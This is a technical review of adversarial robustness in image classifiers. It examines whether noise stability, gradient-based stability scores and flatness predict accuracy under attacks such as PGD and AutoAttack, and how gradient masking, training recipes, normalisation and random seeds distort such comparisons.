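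Resistance to random noise does not always predict resistance to attack. Ford and colleagues found an adversarially trained MNIST network that resisted small attacks better than an ordinary one but did no better under random noise. On CIFAR-10, training with noise raised the tolerated noise level more than adversarial training did, but raised the distance to the nearest error less. Ranking these two networks by noise tolerance would therefore give the wrong order for resistance to small attacks.

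The papers disagree about how much noise training helps against attacks. Ford and colleagues report a moderate improvement, while Sutton and colleagues find little effect and a large loss of accuracy when the noise is strong. In Sutton and colleagues' mildest setting, with uniform noise of up to 0.1 per pixel value, successful attacks needed a smaller average change to the input after noise training for all nine pairs of classes. This may be partly an artefact of their attack, which relies on a single gradient. A single gradient is often a poor guide on an ordinary network, so the attack could have overestimated the distances before noise training more than those after it.

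Testing with noise is more useful for detecting defences that don't work. Ford and colleagues tested several published ImageNet defences that had appeared to resist attacks only because gradient-based methods failed to find the errors. None improved accuracy in Gaussian noise. A defence that moved errors farther from the inputs would normally improve it, though the MNIST network shows that this doesn't always happen.

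### Noise and attack results for 222 models

*Probabilistic Robustness for Free?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) provides the broadest comparison. Its benchmark, PRBench, covers 222 models across seven datasets and ten architectures, including convolutional networks and vision transformers. One of its scores is the average probability that a correctly classified image stays correctly classified under uniform noise, which changes each pixel value by up to a limit γ. This probability is estimated from 100 noisy copies of each image. PRBench also reports accuracy under AutoAttack.

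Adversarial training improves resistance to both random noise and attack. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, standard adversarial training with PGD raises average-case stability at γ = 0.12 from 47% to 95%, and accuracy under AutoAttack from 0% to 46%. Clean accuracy falls from 95% to 84%. Training on uniform noise raises average-case stability to 70% but leaves accuracy under AutoAttack at 0%. Zhang, Wang and colleagues suggest that there may be little practical need for training methods that target noise alone.

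The published results don't include rank correlations between stability under noise and accuracy under attack, but we can calculate them. PRBench has ten ResNet-18 networks trained in different ways on CIFAR-10. Three have zero accuracy under AutoAttack, and the other seven have between 44% and 49%. All seven are more stable under noise than any of the three. But among the seven, only 5 of the 21 pairs have the same network ahead on both stability at γ = 0.12 and accuracy under AutoAttack, so Kendall's τ is −0.52. The most stable network, trained with a method designed to improve noise resistance, has the lowest AutoAttack accuracy of the seven. The differences are only a few percentage points, so the exact value of τ is uncertain, but there is no sign of a positive correlation among these seven networks.

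Comparing architecture families gives a similar result. The table shows average-case stability at γ = 0.12 for the CIFAR-10 networks after ordinary training and after standard adversarial training. DeiT is a vision transformer designed to learn from less data.

| Network | Stability, ordinary training | Stability, adversarial training | AutoAttack accuracy, adversarial training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
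| VGG19 | 52.2% | 94.8% | 43.04% |
| ResNet-18 | 47.1% | 94.9% | 46.34% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 55.6% | 95.3% | 46.71% |
| DeiT-Tiny | 73.2% | 96.4% | 42.71% |
| DeiT-Small | 83.7% | 96.6% | 41.90% |
| ViT-Base | 81.7% | 96.8% | 42.62% |
| ViT-Small | 85.9% | 97.2% | 38.49% |
| ViT-Large | 88.1% | 97.5% | 43.05% |

After adversarial training, every transformer is more stable under noise than every convolutional network. Yet in 14 of the 15 pairs with one network from each family, the convolutional network is more accurate under AutoAttack. The only exception is ViT-Large, which beats VGG19 by 0.01 points. PRBench also has results for all eight networks with four other adversarial methods. Across all five methods, the network that is more stable under noise is less accurate under AutoAttack in 60 of 75 such pairs (80%).

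The two scores are computed over different sets of images, which could affect the ranking. Average-case stability covers only images that the model classifies correctly without noise, while accuracy under AutoAttack covers all images. Multiplying stability by clean accuracy makes both scores fractions of all images. For the networks in the table, this reduces the number of reversed pairs from 14 to 10, which is still most of the 15 pairs.

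Even with ordinary training, the transformers are far more stable under noise than the convolutional networks, but all eight ordinarily trained networks have 0% accuracy under AutoAttack. Only the transformers started from pretrained weights, so the architecture may not be the cause of the difference in stability.

Another possible cause is that resistance to noise and resistance to attack depend on different norms. For a linear classifier, uniform noise of size γ changes g with a standard deviation of γ‖w‖₂/√3, whereas resistance to an ℓ∞ attack depends on ‖w‖₁. If the gradient is spread evenly over all 3,072 input values, noise with γ = 0.12 that flips 1% of predictions corresponds to a boundary at an ℓ∞ distance of 0.74/255, less than a tenth of the usual attack size. The boundary would be farther away if the gradient were concentrated in fewer of them. Ford and colleagues avoided this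 problem by comparing Gaussian noise with ℓ2 distances. PRBench doesn't report gradients, so we can't tell how much this contributes to the reversed pairs.

With larger images, noise stability may not distinguish adversarially trained networks from other networks. PRBench includes ResNet-18 networks trained on 50 ImageNet classes at 224 × 224 pixels. At γ = 0.12, a network trained on Gaussian noise has an average-case stability of 91.0%, compared with 89.8% and 89.1% for networks adversarially trained with TRADES and MART. Under AutoAttack, the noise-trained network has 0% accuracy, while the TRADES and MART networks have 28.9% and 30.1%.

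## When do stability measures and attacks give false readings?

Random noise misses most adversarial examples because it doesn't search for them. PGD searches by following the model's gradient, but that gradient can be zero or misleading. Most stability measures depend on the same gradient, so a fragile model can score well on both a stability measure and a PGD test. Even when gradients are informative, two attacks with the same nominal ε can differ greatly in strength, which changes how models rank.

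### How gradient masking works

Gradient masking occurs when a model has adversarial examples but its gradients don't help an attacker find them. Rounding the inputs is enough to cause it. The earlier two-input classifier, with g = 0.35 and w = (3, 4), has its boundary at an ℓ∞ distance of 0.05, so an attacker with ε = 0.06 can flip its prediction. If the model first rounds each input up to the next multiple of 1/255, g changes by less than 0.03, so the boundary is between 0.050 and 0.054 away, still within the attacker's reach. But the output is now flat except for sudden jumps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere.

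PGD never leaves its starting point when the gradient is zero. If it starts at a random point within ε of the input, it succeeds only when that point is already across the decision boundary, which happens less than 2% of the time here. The model therefore looks robust. It also looks stable, because its input-gradient norm and Fisher norm are both zero, and the search for the largest KL divergence stays at its starting point too.

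Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) distinguish three causes of useless gradients: steps without a usable derivative, such as rounding; randomness in the defence; and very deep computations that make gradients vanish or explode. They examined defences from ICLR 2018, a major machine learning conference, and found that seven relied on these effects. Their new attacks broke six completely and the seventh partially.

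Gradient masking makes a model look both stable and robust mainly when the gradients vanish. Exploding or very noisy gradients can also defeat PGD, but they raise a slope-based score, which makes the model look less stable.

### The dispute over CLEVER

CLEVER estimates a safe distance without running an attack, by dividing the margin by the steepest slope it finds near the image. Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, used a staircase function to argue that gradient masking can still inflate this estimate. If every sampled gradient is zero, the estimated slope is also zero, and the score rises to its cap, R. With R = 5, as in the CLEVER paper, the score for the rounded classifier would be about 100 times the true ℓ∞ distance.

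CLEVER is only meant for functions with a finite Lipschitz constant, which a staircase function doesn't have. Goodfellow therefore replaces each jump with a steep, narrow ramp, which makes the constant finite. But the narrower the ramps, the less likely a random sample is to land on one.

For images, CLEVER would miss the ramps only if they covered less than about one part in 1.6 billion of each step, which is usually too narrow for 32-bit arithmetic to represent. CLEVER takes 512,000 samples for each competing class, and a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, which gives about 1.6 billion chances to land on a ramp. In Goodfellow's illustration, the ramps cover a fifth of each step and are five times as steep as the original function. With ramps that wide, every sample would hit hundreds of them. For a linear model, the ℓ2 norm of the gradient would be about √5, or 2.2, times too large, so CLEVER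 would underestimate the distance.

Goodfellow's second argument is about computer arithmetic. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so any function that isn't constant changes in small jumps. A sigmoid unit, which squeezes its input into the range from 0 to 1, can saturate until its gradient rounds to exactly zero. CLEVER does not detect this, so a good score can come from either a robust model or a failed measurement.

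Weng and colleagues replied that CLEVER uses a network's raw scores, so a saturated softmax at the output does not affect it. It also samples many points around the image, so a flat patch at the image itself is unlikely to distort its estimate. They compute gradients by automatic differentiation, not from differences between nearby outputs, and argue that this avoids the rounding problem. They also intend CLEVER for people who know how their model works and can therefore run any rounding step normally but ignore it when computing the gradient. In the two-input example, this restores the slopes of 3 and 4.

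They tested this workaround on an ImageNet DenseNet with two transformations that mask gradients, JPEG compression and a reduction from eight to three bits per colour. The average scores fell by 19% to 28%, depending on the transformation and the hypothetical attack's target class. If the masking had distorted the scores, they would have risen.

The reply deals with a rounding step that the user knows about, but not with an unknown cause of masking, which was the point of Goodfellow's complaint about missing warnings. For example, using raw scores does not help if units inside the network saturate. When training produces the masking, there is no single step to ignore.

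### Training against a one-step attack

Adversarial training with PGD is slow because it attacks every batch of training images several times over. A faster version uses a one-step attack called the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, showed that this can work nearly as well as PGD training. They also identified a failure that they called catastrophic overfitting. These are their CIFAR-10 results under 50 steps of PGD with ten random restarts, at ε = 8/255:

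| Attack used in training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FGSM from the image, step 8/255 | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| FGSM from a random point, step 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| FGSM from a random point, step 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| FGSM from a random point, step 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% |
| Seven-step PGD | 82.46% | 50.69% |

You can't tell which networks failed from their clean accuracy or their accuracy under the attack used in training. In *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021), accuracy under FGSM, the training attack, suddenly jumps around the 13th pass through the training data, just as accuracy under ten-step PGD collapses. The jump occurs on test images too, so the network has overfitted to the attack rather than to the training images.

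Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, tracked the collapse in much finer steps. Within 100 batches, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11% while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine similarity between the directions of the one-step training attack and PGD (1 if identical) fell from 0.82 to 0.00, no better than random noise. Three-step PGD with a step size of 2/255 was also misleading, since it put robust accuracy at 86% for a network that was not robust to ten steps.

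Pan also kept a running average of the weights, which retained 44% to 46% robust accuracy throughout. Along a straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed weights, the training loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level, but the network lost 69% to 77% of its robustness. Because the loss barely changes along this line, minimizing it cannot return the network to the robust weights.

During the collapse, images with the smallest margins tended to fail first, and two separately trained networks failed on images in a similar order (Spearman correlation 0.48). This fits the finding by Ngnawé and colleagues that margins identify the vulnerable images within one model.

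There is still no agreed explanation for the collapse. Pan notes that enlarging the scores in the last layer can leave every clean prediction unchanged while shrinking the loss gradient, which stalls short attacks. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead compares the collapse to a backdoor, a hidden pattern that triggers a particular answer. In this account, the attack's changes to the image act as a weak trigger that reveals the class to the network.

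Training for stability can make masking worse. Pan's method penalises the difference between a network's scores on a clean image and on an attacked one. When Pan instead measured the difference from the attack's random starting point, the network could reduce the penalty by flattening the gradient that the attack uses. This could lower the measured instability without making the network more robust, and the network lost all its robustness.

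Even so, stability measures often detect weaknesses that a one-step attack misses. When two of Kim and colleagues' networks differ only in the number of attack steps used in training, the input-gradient norm identifies the more robust one about 87% of the time, even though computing it involves no search for adversarial inputs. Masking can also occur without one-step training. Talluri cites research that found it in TRADES networks for some combinations of batch size, learning rate and penalty strength.

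### Flat regions where the model is wrong

A stability measure can also be accurate and still mislead, because a model's output can be very stable around a wrong answer. Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*, study flatness, which usually means that the loss changes little when the weights change slightly. They measure its opposite, sharpness, in the last layer:

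κ = ‖w‖² · Σⱼ pⱼ(1 − pⱼ) · ‖φ‖²,

where w is the layer's weights, φ the features it receives and pⱼ the probability of class j. They then connect changes in the weights to changes in the image. For a network at a minimum of its loss, they prove that an ℓ2 change of size δ to the image raises the loss by at most

(L²κ / 2r²) δ² + (kmL⁶ / 24r³) δ³.

Here L is the Lipschitz constant of the layers that produce the features, r is a lower limit on the features' length, k is the number of classes and m is the number of features. When the loss is perfectly flat, the first term disappears but the second remains, so flatness guarantees robustness only within a limited distance. That distance shrinks quickly as L grows. Walter and colleagues do not present the bound as a practical guarantee.

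To test the effect of flatness, researchers multiplied the last layer's weights by up to 50 without retraining the network. This made the loss much flatter for correctly classified images. During an attack, the loss stayed almost constant for a while before rising sharply. As with the Fisher norm, the loss was flatter only because the network was more confident, and the network's decision boundary hadn't moved.

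In another experiment, Walter and colleagues tracked sharpness while ten-step PGD attacked a normally trained ResNet-18 at ε = 8/255. Sharpness peaked near the decision boundary and then fell almost to zero, while the loss kept rising before it levelled off. The attacked images ended up in flat regions where the network misclassified them with high confidence, which they call the "Uncanny Valley".

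Sharpness peaks at the decision boundary because its formula includes the sum of pⱼ(1 − pⱼ). With two classes, this sum is 0.5 at the boundary, where both probabilities are one half, but only about 0.02 when one class has a probability of 99%, whether or not that class is correct. A low sharpness value at an image is therefore evidence that the model is confident, but it can count as evidence of robustness only after the prediction is checked against the image's label.

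Walter and colleagues found similar results for three other convolutional designs. They note that their argument for looking only at the last layer does not extend to transformers, because attention can add its own curvature.

### When PGD supplies both measurements

Kim and colleagues used ten-step PGD to measure robust accuracy and also to find the largest KL divergence and Lipschitz ratio. One reason was consistency, since several stability measures already rely on PGD. But this makes the comparison partly circular. If gradient masking stops one search, it will probably stop the other too, so the same failure produces a low KL divergence and a high robust accuracy.

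Gradient masking could create a correlation between measured stability and measured robust accuracy where no real link exists. Suppose that ten models all have a true robust accuracy of zero, and that five of them mask their gradients. Those five look more stable and more robust than the others, so both measures rank all 25 pairs with one model from each group the same way. If the order within each group is random, the other 20 pairs split evenly between agreement and disagreement. Kendall's τ is then 25/45, or about 0.56.

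Kim and colleagues checked PGD against a stronger attack, AutoAttack. For 30 CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench, they calculated the gap between training and test robust accuracy under each attack. The two sets of gaps were almost linearly related, with two exceptions. One was a model trained with MMA, a method that maximises the distance from each image to the decision boundary. Ngnawé and colleagues' exceptions also came from this kind of training.

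This check makes it unlikely that masking explains most of the results for well-tested models. It provides weaker evidence about Kim and colleagues' own 1,344 networks, because many of them were trained against a one-step attack, while RobustBench mostly lists defences that hold up reasonably well. The check also compares gaps rather than robust accuracy on the test set. Repeating it on a sample of the 1,344 networks would answer the question more directly.

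*Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020) treats it as a strong warning sign of masking when attacks without gradient access succeed and attacks with access fail. Another test is to let the attacker change every pixel by any amount, which should reduce accuracy to zero. In *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a study of networks that read voting ballots, one iterative attack with no effective limit still left a ResNet-20 with 16% accuracy.

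Passing such tests does not prove that the gradients are informative. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) presents a defence that passes a popular checklist of five warning signs, even though gradient masking is the main source of its apparent robustness. Masking can also occur without a deliberate defence. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (2026) cites research that identifies rounding errors as a fundamental reason why gradient attacks overestimate robustness.

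Measurements of how an attack proceeds can also mislead. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) recorded all 20 steps of PGD on 3,000 images per model, using small networks trained on pictures of clothing. The average rise in loss and the agreement between successive gradients looked similar for adversarially trained networks with very different robust accuracies. The number of steps before the prediction flipped distinguished the networks more clearly, but recording it requires a full attack.

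### How the choice of attack changes rankings

If two attacks rank the same models differently, a stability score cannot match both rankings. Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, compared two attack protocols on 326 ImageNet models. Their own protocol divides accuracy under FGSM and accuracy under ten-step PGD each by clean accuracy, then takes the geometric mean of the two ratios. A model that keeps 40% of its clean accuracy under FGSM and 10% under PGD scores √(0.4 × 0.1) = 0.20.

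The average score was 0.20 under this protocol but only 0.04 under AutoAttack, and the rank correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.64. If the scores are roughly bell-shaped, the two protocols rank about 73% of model pairs in the same order. A stability score that matched this protocol's ranking perfectly would then misorder more than a quarter of pairs under AutoAttack.

Some training methods look robust under only one of the protocols:

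| Models | FGSM and PGD | AutoAttack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 19 models with ordinary training | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| The same designs with the A1 recipe | 0.47 | 0.05 |
| 11 adversarially trained models | 0.52 | 0.68 |

The A1 recipe trains models for 600 passes through the data, without adversarial examples. These models look almost as robust as the adversarially trained ones under FGSM and PGD, but nearly all of that robustness disappears under AutoAttack, as we would expect if the A1 models mask their gradients.

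The last row shows that the two protocols also allow different changes to the image. AutoAttack should not leave a model with higher accuracy than PGD at the same ε, yet the adversarially trained models score higher under AutoAttack. Either AutoAttack ran with a smaller ε, or PGD exceeded its limit. The published PGD formula takes ten steps of 8/255 each and does not project the image back into the allowed region. Either way, the A1 result is more suspicious, because those models resisted the attack with larger changes but failed against the one with smaller changes.

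Hesse and colleagues list averages of 0.11 for convolutional networks and 0.20 for transformers both under their own protocol and under AutoAttack. This is probably a copying error, because the average across all models fell by four-fifths under AutoAttack. The published values therefore can't be used for the most important comparison here, which is between model families.

Hesse and colleagues prefer their own protocol because AutoAttack reduces the accuracy of nearly all ordinary models to almost zero, which makes the models hard to compare. But ordinary models are that fragile, so the differences that remain under a weaker attack may mostly reflect how often the attack fails.

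Even the same attack can give different results in different software. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) tested 102 attack implementations and scored each by how closely it matched the best result from all of them combined. APGD, the improved version of PGD used in AutoAttack, scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10 in one library and 26% in another. Cinà and colleagues say such gaps often come from details like the number of restarts or the choice of loss.

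### Unequal attacks on small networks

In *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness* (November 2026), Ismalej, Cloninger and Mishne seem to show that stability and robust accuracy rank defences in opposite orders. They trained 48 small networks on 1,000 handwritten digits from MNIST. Three had ordinary training, and each of the other 45 was trained against one of three single-step attacks at one of five sizes. To measure stability, they averaged how far an attack moved each image's representation in the last hidden layer. They divided this average by the typical distance between the representations of two unmodified images, so the scale of the representations does not affect the result.

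Each network was tested against the attack it had trained on, and the networks trained on the "ℓ∞" attack lost the least accuracy. But at the three largest attack sizes, their representations moved the most among the defended networks. The representations of the networks trained on FGSM moved the least.

The accuracy comparison was unfair because the attacks differed in strength. FGSM changes every pixel by ε. The "ℓ∞" attack scales the gradient so that its largest entry equals ε, so most pixels change much less. To a first approximation, FGSM raises the loss by ε‖∇L‖₁ and the other attack raises it by ε‖∇L‖₂²/‖∇L‖∞, which is never larger. At a nominal ε of 8/255, the average ℓ2 norm of the changes was 0.67 for FGSM and 0.16 for the "ℓ∞" attack.

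The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each type of network lost at this setting. The ℓ2 attack had its own limit of 0.5.

| Training | Own attack | FGSM | ℓ2 attack | "ℓ∞" attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | – | 23.2 | 16.8 | 5.5 |
| FGSM | 10.5 | 10.5 | 10.7 | 3.0 |
| ℓ2 attack | 11.2 | 12.3 | 11.2 | 3.5 |
| "ℓ∞" attack | 4.4 | 15.3 | 12.9 | 4.4 |

Even the undefended networks lost only 5.5 points to the "ℓ∞" attack, so a loss of 4.4 points is only slightly better. Under any one attack, the networks trained on FGSM lose the least of the three defended types, and those trained on the "ℓ∞" attack lose the most. This order matches the stability of their representations, so stability and accuracy under attack no longer disagree.

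The "ℓ∞" training did not make representations less stable either. In all 45 combinations of defence, attack and size, representations moved no more in the defended networks than in the undefended ones. Under the largest FGSM attack, for example, the movement was 0.414 for ordinary training, 0.300 for "ℓ∞" training and 0.206 for FGSM training. Accuracy fell by 85.6, 72.1 and 32.6 points, respectively.

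The study may overstate the lead of the FGSM-trained networks, because it uses only single-step attacks. At the largest attack size, these networks keep 53.3% accuracy under FGSM but only 38.9% under the ℓ2 attack. For the undefended networks, FGSM is more damaging than the ℓ2 attack. The FGSM-trained networks may therefore have overfitted to the attack they were trained on, and testing this would require a multi-step attack such as PGD.

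## Which differences between models can create or hide a correlation?

The choice of models can create a correlation between stability and robust accuracy, or hide a real one, even when every model faces the same strong attack.

### Mixing defended and undefended models

Suppose a study includes ten ordinarily trained models with zero robust accuracy and ten adversarially trained ones, and every adversarially trained model is more stable than every ordinary one. The 20 models make 190 pairs. Stability correctly orders all 100 pairs with one model from each group. The 45 pairs of ordinary models are tied on robust accuracy. If stability is unrelated to robustness among the adversarially trained models, it will order about half of their 45 pairs correctly and half incorrectly. Kendall's τ is then about 100/190, or 0.53.

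A significance test doesn't detect this problem. The p-value, which is the probability of getting at least as strong a correlation by chance, is about 0.0005 here. But a label recording only whether each model was adversarially trained would also give a τ of 0.53. That τ also depends on the mix of models. With two ordinary models and 18 adversarially trained ones, it would be 36/190, or 0.19.

Any property that adversarial training changes can correlate with robust accuracy in this way. For example, Hesse and colleagues measured shape bias, the tendency to recognise an object by its shape instead of its texture. It averaged 0.29 for models with ordinary training and 0.72 for adversarially trained versions of the same designs. Shape bias would therefore probably separate the two groups well, though it doesn't measure local stability. Reporting τ separately for each group solves this problem.

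Comparing only the best models on a leaderboard, by contrast, weakens the correlation. If stability and robust accuracy follow a joint normal distribution with a Pearson correlation of 0.7, the correlation among the most robust tenth of models is only about 0.37. The relationship is the same, but robust accuracy varies less within that group, so other influences on stability account for more of its variation. Among Talluri's ten RobustBench models, the τ between a small loss gradient and robust accuracy similarly drops from 0.78 for all ten to 0.50 for the five most robust. To avoid this, a study should include both weakly and strongly defended models and report the range of robust accuracy alongside τ.

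### Training recipes and data

Models from different families usually also differ in how people trained them. Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, compared a convolutional ResNet-50 with DeiT-S, a transformer of about the same size. They adversarially trained both on ImageNet and attacked them at ε = 4/255:

| Network | Clean accuracy | 10-step PGD | 100-step PGD | AutoAttack |
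| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50 with ReLU | 66.77% | 34.19% | 32.26% | 26.41% |
| ResNet-50 with GELU | 67.38% | 40.98% | 40.27% | 35.51% |
| DeiT-S (uses GELU) | 66.50% | 41.03% | 40.32% | 35.50% |

Replacing the ResNet's ReLU units with GELU eliminated the nine-point lead that the transformer, DeiT-S, had under AutoAttack. If DeiT-S also had a lower Lipschitz constant than the ReLU network, a comparison of only these two models would appear to support stability as a predictor of robustness across families. Measuring the GELU network's constant as well would show whether the constant follows robustness or just the model family.

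Using an identical training recipe for both families can favour one over the other. When Bai and colleagues trained DeiT-S with the ResNet's optimiser and without strong image augmentation, its accuracy under 100-step PGD fell to 31.9%, slightly below the ReLU network's. Adversarial training of the ResNet collapsed with the transformer's optimiser. Each family needs a recipe that suits it, so a study can reasonably match only the training data, the attack used in training and the effort spent on tuning.

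*A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) fine-tunes 40 pretrained networks with two adversarial losses and three training protocols on six datasets, and tunes each of the 1,440 configurations separately. Convolutional and hybrid networks gained more than transformers from using TRADES instead of standard adversarial training, so the most robust family can depend on the loss. TRADES also directly penalises changes in the output under small input changes. A collection with mostly TRADES-trained convolutional networks and mostly standard transformers could therefore show a correlation that comes from the loss.

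Pretraining matters as well. Networks adversarially trained before fine-tuning took the top three places after five passes through the data, but the best of them came ninth after 50. Tuning wasn't perfectly even either. The study fixed total compute rather than the number of trials per network, so slower networks probably got fewer trials.

Published models are rarely this well matched. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) uses four public ImageNet models, all trained with three-step PGD at ε = 4/255. The ResNet-101 had a relatively short training schedule, while the vision transformer, Swin transformer and ConvNeXt trained for 300 passes through the data with a different optimiser and stronger augmentation. The gap between the ResNet and the transformers therefore reflects training recipe as well as model family. Comparing the transformers with ConvNeXt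 is more useful because ConvNeXt is a convolutional network trained with their recipe.

Differences in training recipe and data may reverse the sign of a correlation. Hesse and colleagues measured the share of clean accuracy that models keep under noise, blur and other ordinary corruptions, which is related to stability. Across all 326 models, this share did not correlate significantly with robustness to attack. The correlation was positive among transformers and negative among convolutional networks, but the negative correlation appeared only in convolutional networks trained on ImageNet-1k, the smaller version of ImageNet. With a smaller pool of models, like the one in an earlier study, they found a correlation of 0.65.

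The negative correlation may come partly from models trained with the A1 recipe or two shorter versions of it. These models look robust under the study's own attacks but not under AutoAttack, and they scored only 0.04 to 0.06 under ordinary corruptions. A few dozen such models could produce a negative correlation by themselves.

Differences in clean accuracy can also hide a correlation between stability and accuracy under attack. In Wu and colleagues' comparison of network widths, wider networks were less stable but more accurate on clean inputs. To account for this, researchers can compare models with similar clean accuracy, as Bai and colleagues did, or test whether adding stability improves a prediction that already uses clean accuracy.

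### Image size, pixel scale and number of classes

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues isolated the effect of image size by copying pixels to enlarge CIFAR-10 images from 32 pixels per side to 64, 128 and 256. They trained similar convolutional networks with equal numbers of parameters at each size. Clean accuracy hardly changed, but the networks became more vulnerable to small ℓ∞ attacks as the images got larger. The ℓ1 norm of the loss gradient also grew linearly with √d (d is the number of input values), which increased eightfold from the smallest images to the largest.

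In theory, the gradient's ℓ2 norm doesn't grow with the input dimension d, although this result strictly applies only to networks at the start of training. A score based on the ℓ2 norm could therefore stay the same while larger images made networks more vulnerable, which would hide a correlation in a study that mixed image sizes. Strong adversarial training weakened and eventually removed the effect of image size, so the problem should be worst for models trained without it.

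The measured slope also depends on whether a study uses the original pixels or the resized ones. If a network enlarges a 32-pixel image to 224 pixels by copying each pixel into a 7 × 7 block, the slope for one original pixel is the sum of the slopes for its 49 copies. The gradient's ℓ2 norm can therefore be up to seven times as large for the original image as for the enlarged one. A study can measure slopes and run attacks on the same original pixels for every model by treating the enlargement as part of the classifier.

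Pixel normalisation can create a spurious correlation between stability and robustness. Most networks subtract a mean from each pixel value and divide by a standard deviation, which is about 0.2 for CIFAR-10 on a scale from 0 to 1. A slope of 5 per normalised unit is therefore a slope of 25 per raw unit, and an attack that may change normalised values by 8/255 can change raw values by only 1.6/255. If a study used normalised units for one family and raw units for the others, that family would look five times as stable as it is. It would also look more robust, because the attack on it would be a fifth of the intended size.

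The simplest way to prevent this is to put the normalisation inside the classifier and define every attack on raw pixels, as *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) does for both convolutional networks and transformers. Otherwise, the raw-pixel ε has to be divided by each channel's standard deviation. *When Fusion Helps and When It Breaks* (2026) does this for networks that take normalised images, and also converts the limits on valid pixel values.

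The number of classes is harder to correct for. In *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (2020), classifiers with more classes were less robust to a one-step attack, even with the total number of training images fixed at 10,000. *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically* (2019) found the same pattern on MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10. *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (2018) derives a theoretical bound under which small changes become more likely to fool a classifier as equally common classes are added.

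These results could mean that a task with more classes is harder. *Robustness from Simple Classifiers* (2020) therefore used the same task throughout, which was to tell one class from all the others, and varied only how many of the other classes the network had to distinguish. Networks with six outputs differed little in robustness from those with ten, but networks with four or two were significantly more robust. *Feature Averaging* reports the opposite for a different fixed task, which was to tell apart two groups of five classes. Networks trained with all ten labels resisted PGD better than networks trained with two. That experiment added up the scores within each group, which may explain the difference.

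The number of classes also affects the score itself. Yang and colleagues' Lipschitz constant adds up the changes in all the outputs, so it tends to be higher with more classes. Because no reliable correction is available, it is safer to calculate τ separately for each dataset.

### Random seeds

Two networks with the same design and training procedure still differ if they are trained from different random seeds. To measure how much this matters, Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten small residual networks with different seeds on MNIST and ten more to detect frost in pictures of Mars. Training stopped once test accuracy reached 99.4% on MNIST or 84% on the Mars images, so all the networks for a task were almost equally accurate.

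They then ran a verifier on 100 test images per network, for up to five minutes per image. A verifier is a program that tries to prove that no allowed change to an image alters the network's prediction. The share of images with a proof is a lower bound on prediction stability. They also split the images into two halves and checked whether the same networks did well on both.

| Images | ε | Average share proved stable | Standard deviation across seeds | Correlation between halves |
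| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 points | 0.99 |
| MNIST | 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 points | 0.99 |
| MNIST | 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 points | 0.97 |
| Mars | 0.0003 | 77.3% | 6.0 points | 0.83 |
| Mars | 0.0006 | 62.1% | 5.9 points | 0.31 |
| Mars | 0.0009 | 39.1% | 11.8 points | 0.73 |

The standard deviation in clean accuracy was only 0.06 points on MNIST and 0.2 on the Mars images. The MNIST networks really differ in certified stability, since the two halves give nearly the same ranking. Much of the variation in certified stability on the Mars images may be noise, because with 100 images and an average near 60%, chance alone could produce a standard deviation of up to about five points.

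The MNIST result is less extreme than it looks, because the average share falls by about 30 points for each 0.001 increase in ε. A seed that changed all of a network's safe distances by about 15% could therefore move its score by 30 points. The verifier's time limit may also add variation, because some networks are harder to verify than others. Le and Cao point out that their standard deviations exceed the improvements of 2 to 10 points in 11 papers on certified robustness, none of which reports confidence intervals. But most networks in those papers were trained specifically for certification, whereas Le and Cao used ordinary training, so the variation may be smaller in those papers.

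Accuracy under attack varies far less between adversarially trained networks. In *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training* (2023), five ResNet-18 networks with standard adversarial training on CIFAR-10 had a standard deviation of 0.18 points under 100-step PGD. In *Long-tailed Adversarial Training with Self-Distillation* (2025), the figure was 0.15 points over five runs on a version of CIFAR-100 with unequal class sizes. *Robustifying ℓ∞ Adversarial Training to the Union of Perturbation Models* (2021) found more variation, 0.6 and 0.7 points, over four runs of two methods. The attack's random numbers matter even less, since Croce and colleagues got nearly identical results when they repeated AutoAttack with four seeds on each of four models.

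Random training seeds could reverse the order of two leaderboard models that are half a point apart, but not of two that are ten points apart. The larger risk is that the stability score varies between seeds, which would hide a correlation. If only half of the variance in the score comes from differences between designs, a true correlation of 0.8 will appear as 0.8 × √0.5, or about 0.57. Averaging each model's results over several seeds reduces this error.

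### Counting independent models

With four models, even a perfect match between the stability and accuracy rankings is weak evidence of a correlation. Two of the 24 possible orders give a Kendall's τ of 1 or −1, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 0.083, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05. With five models, the smallest possible p-value is 0.017. With ten, τ has to be about 0.5 to reach the threshold, and with 30, about 0.25.

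Across the four designs compared, the τ of 0.67 between the networks' scores and CW success has a two-sided p-value of 0.33. Zhang and colleagues argue that 500 images per network give statistically stable estimates, but more images only make each network's score more precise and don't add networks to the comparison.

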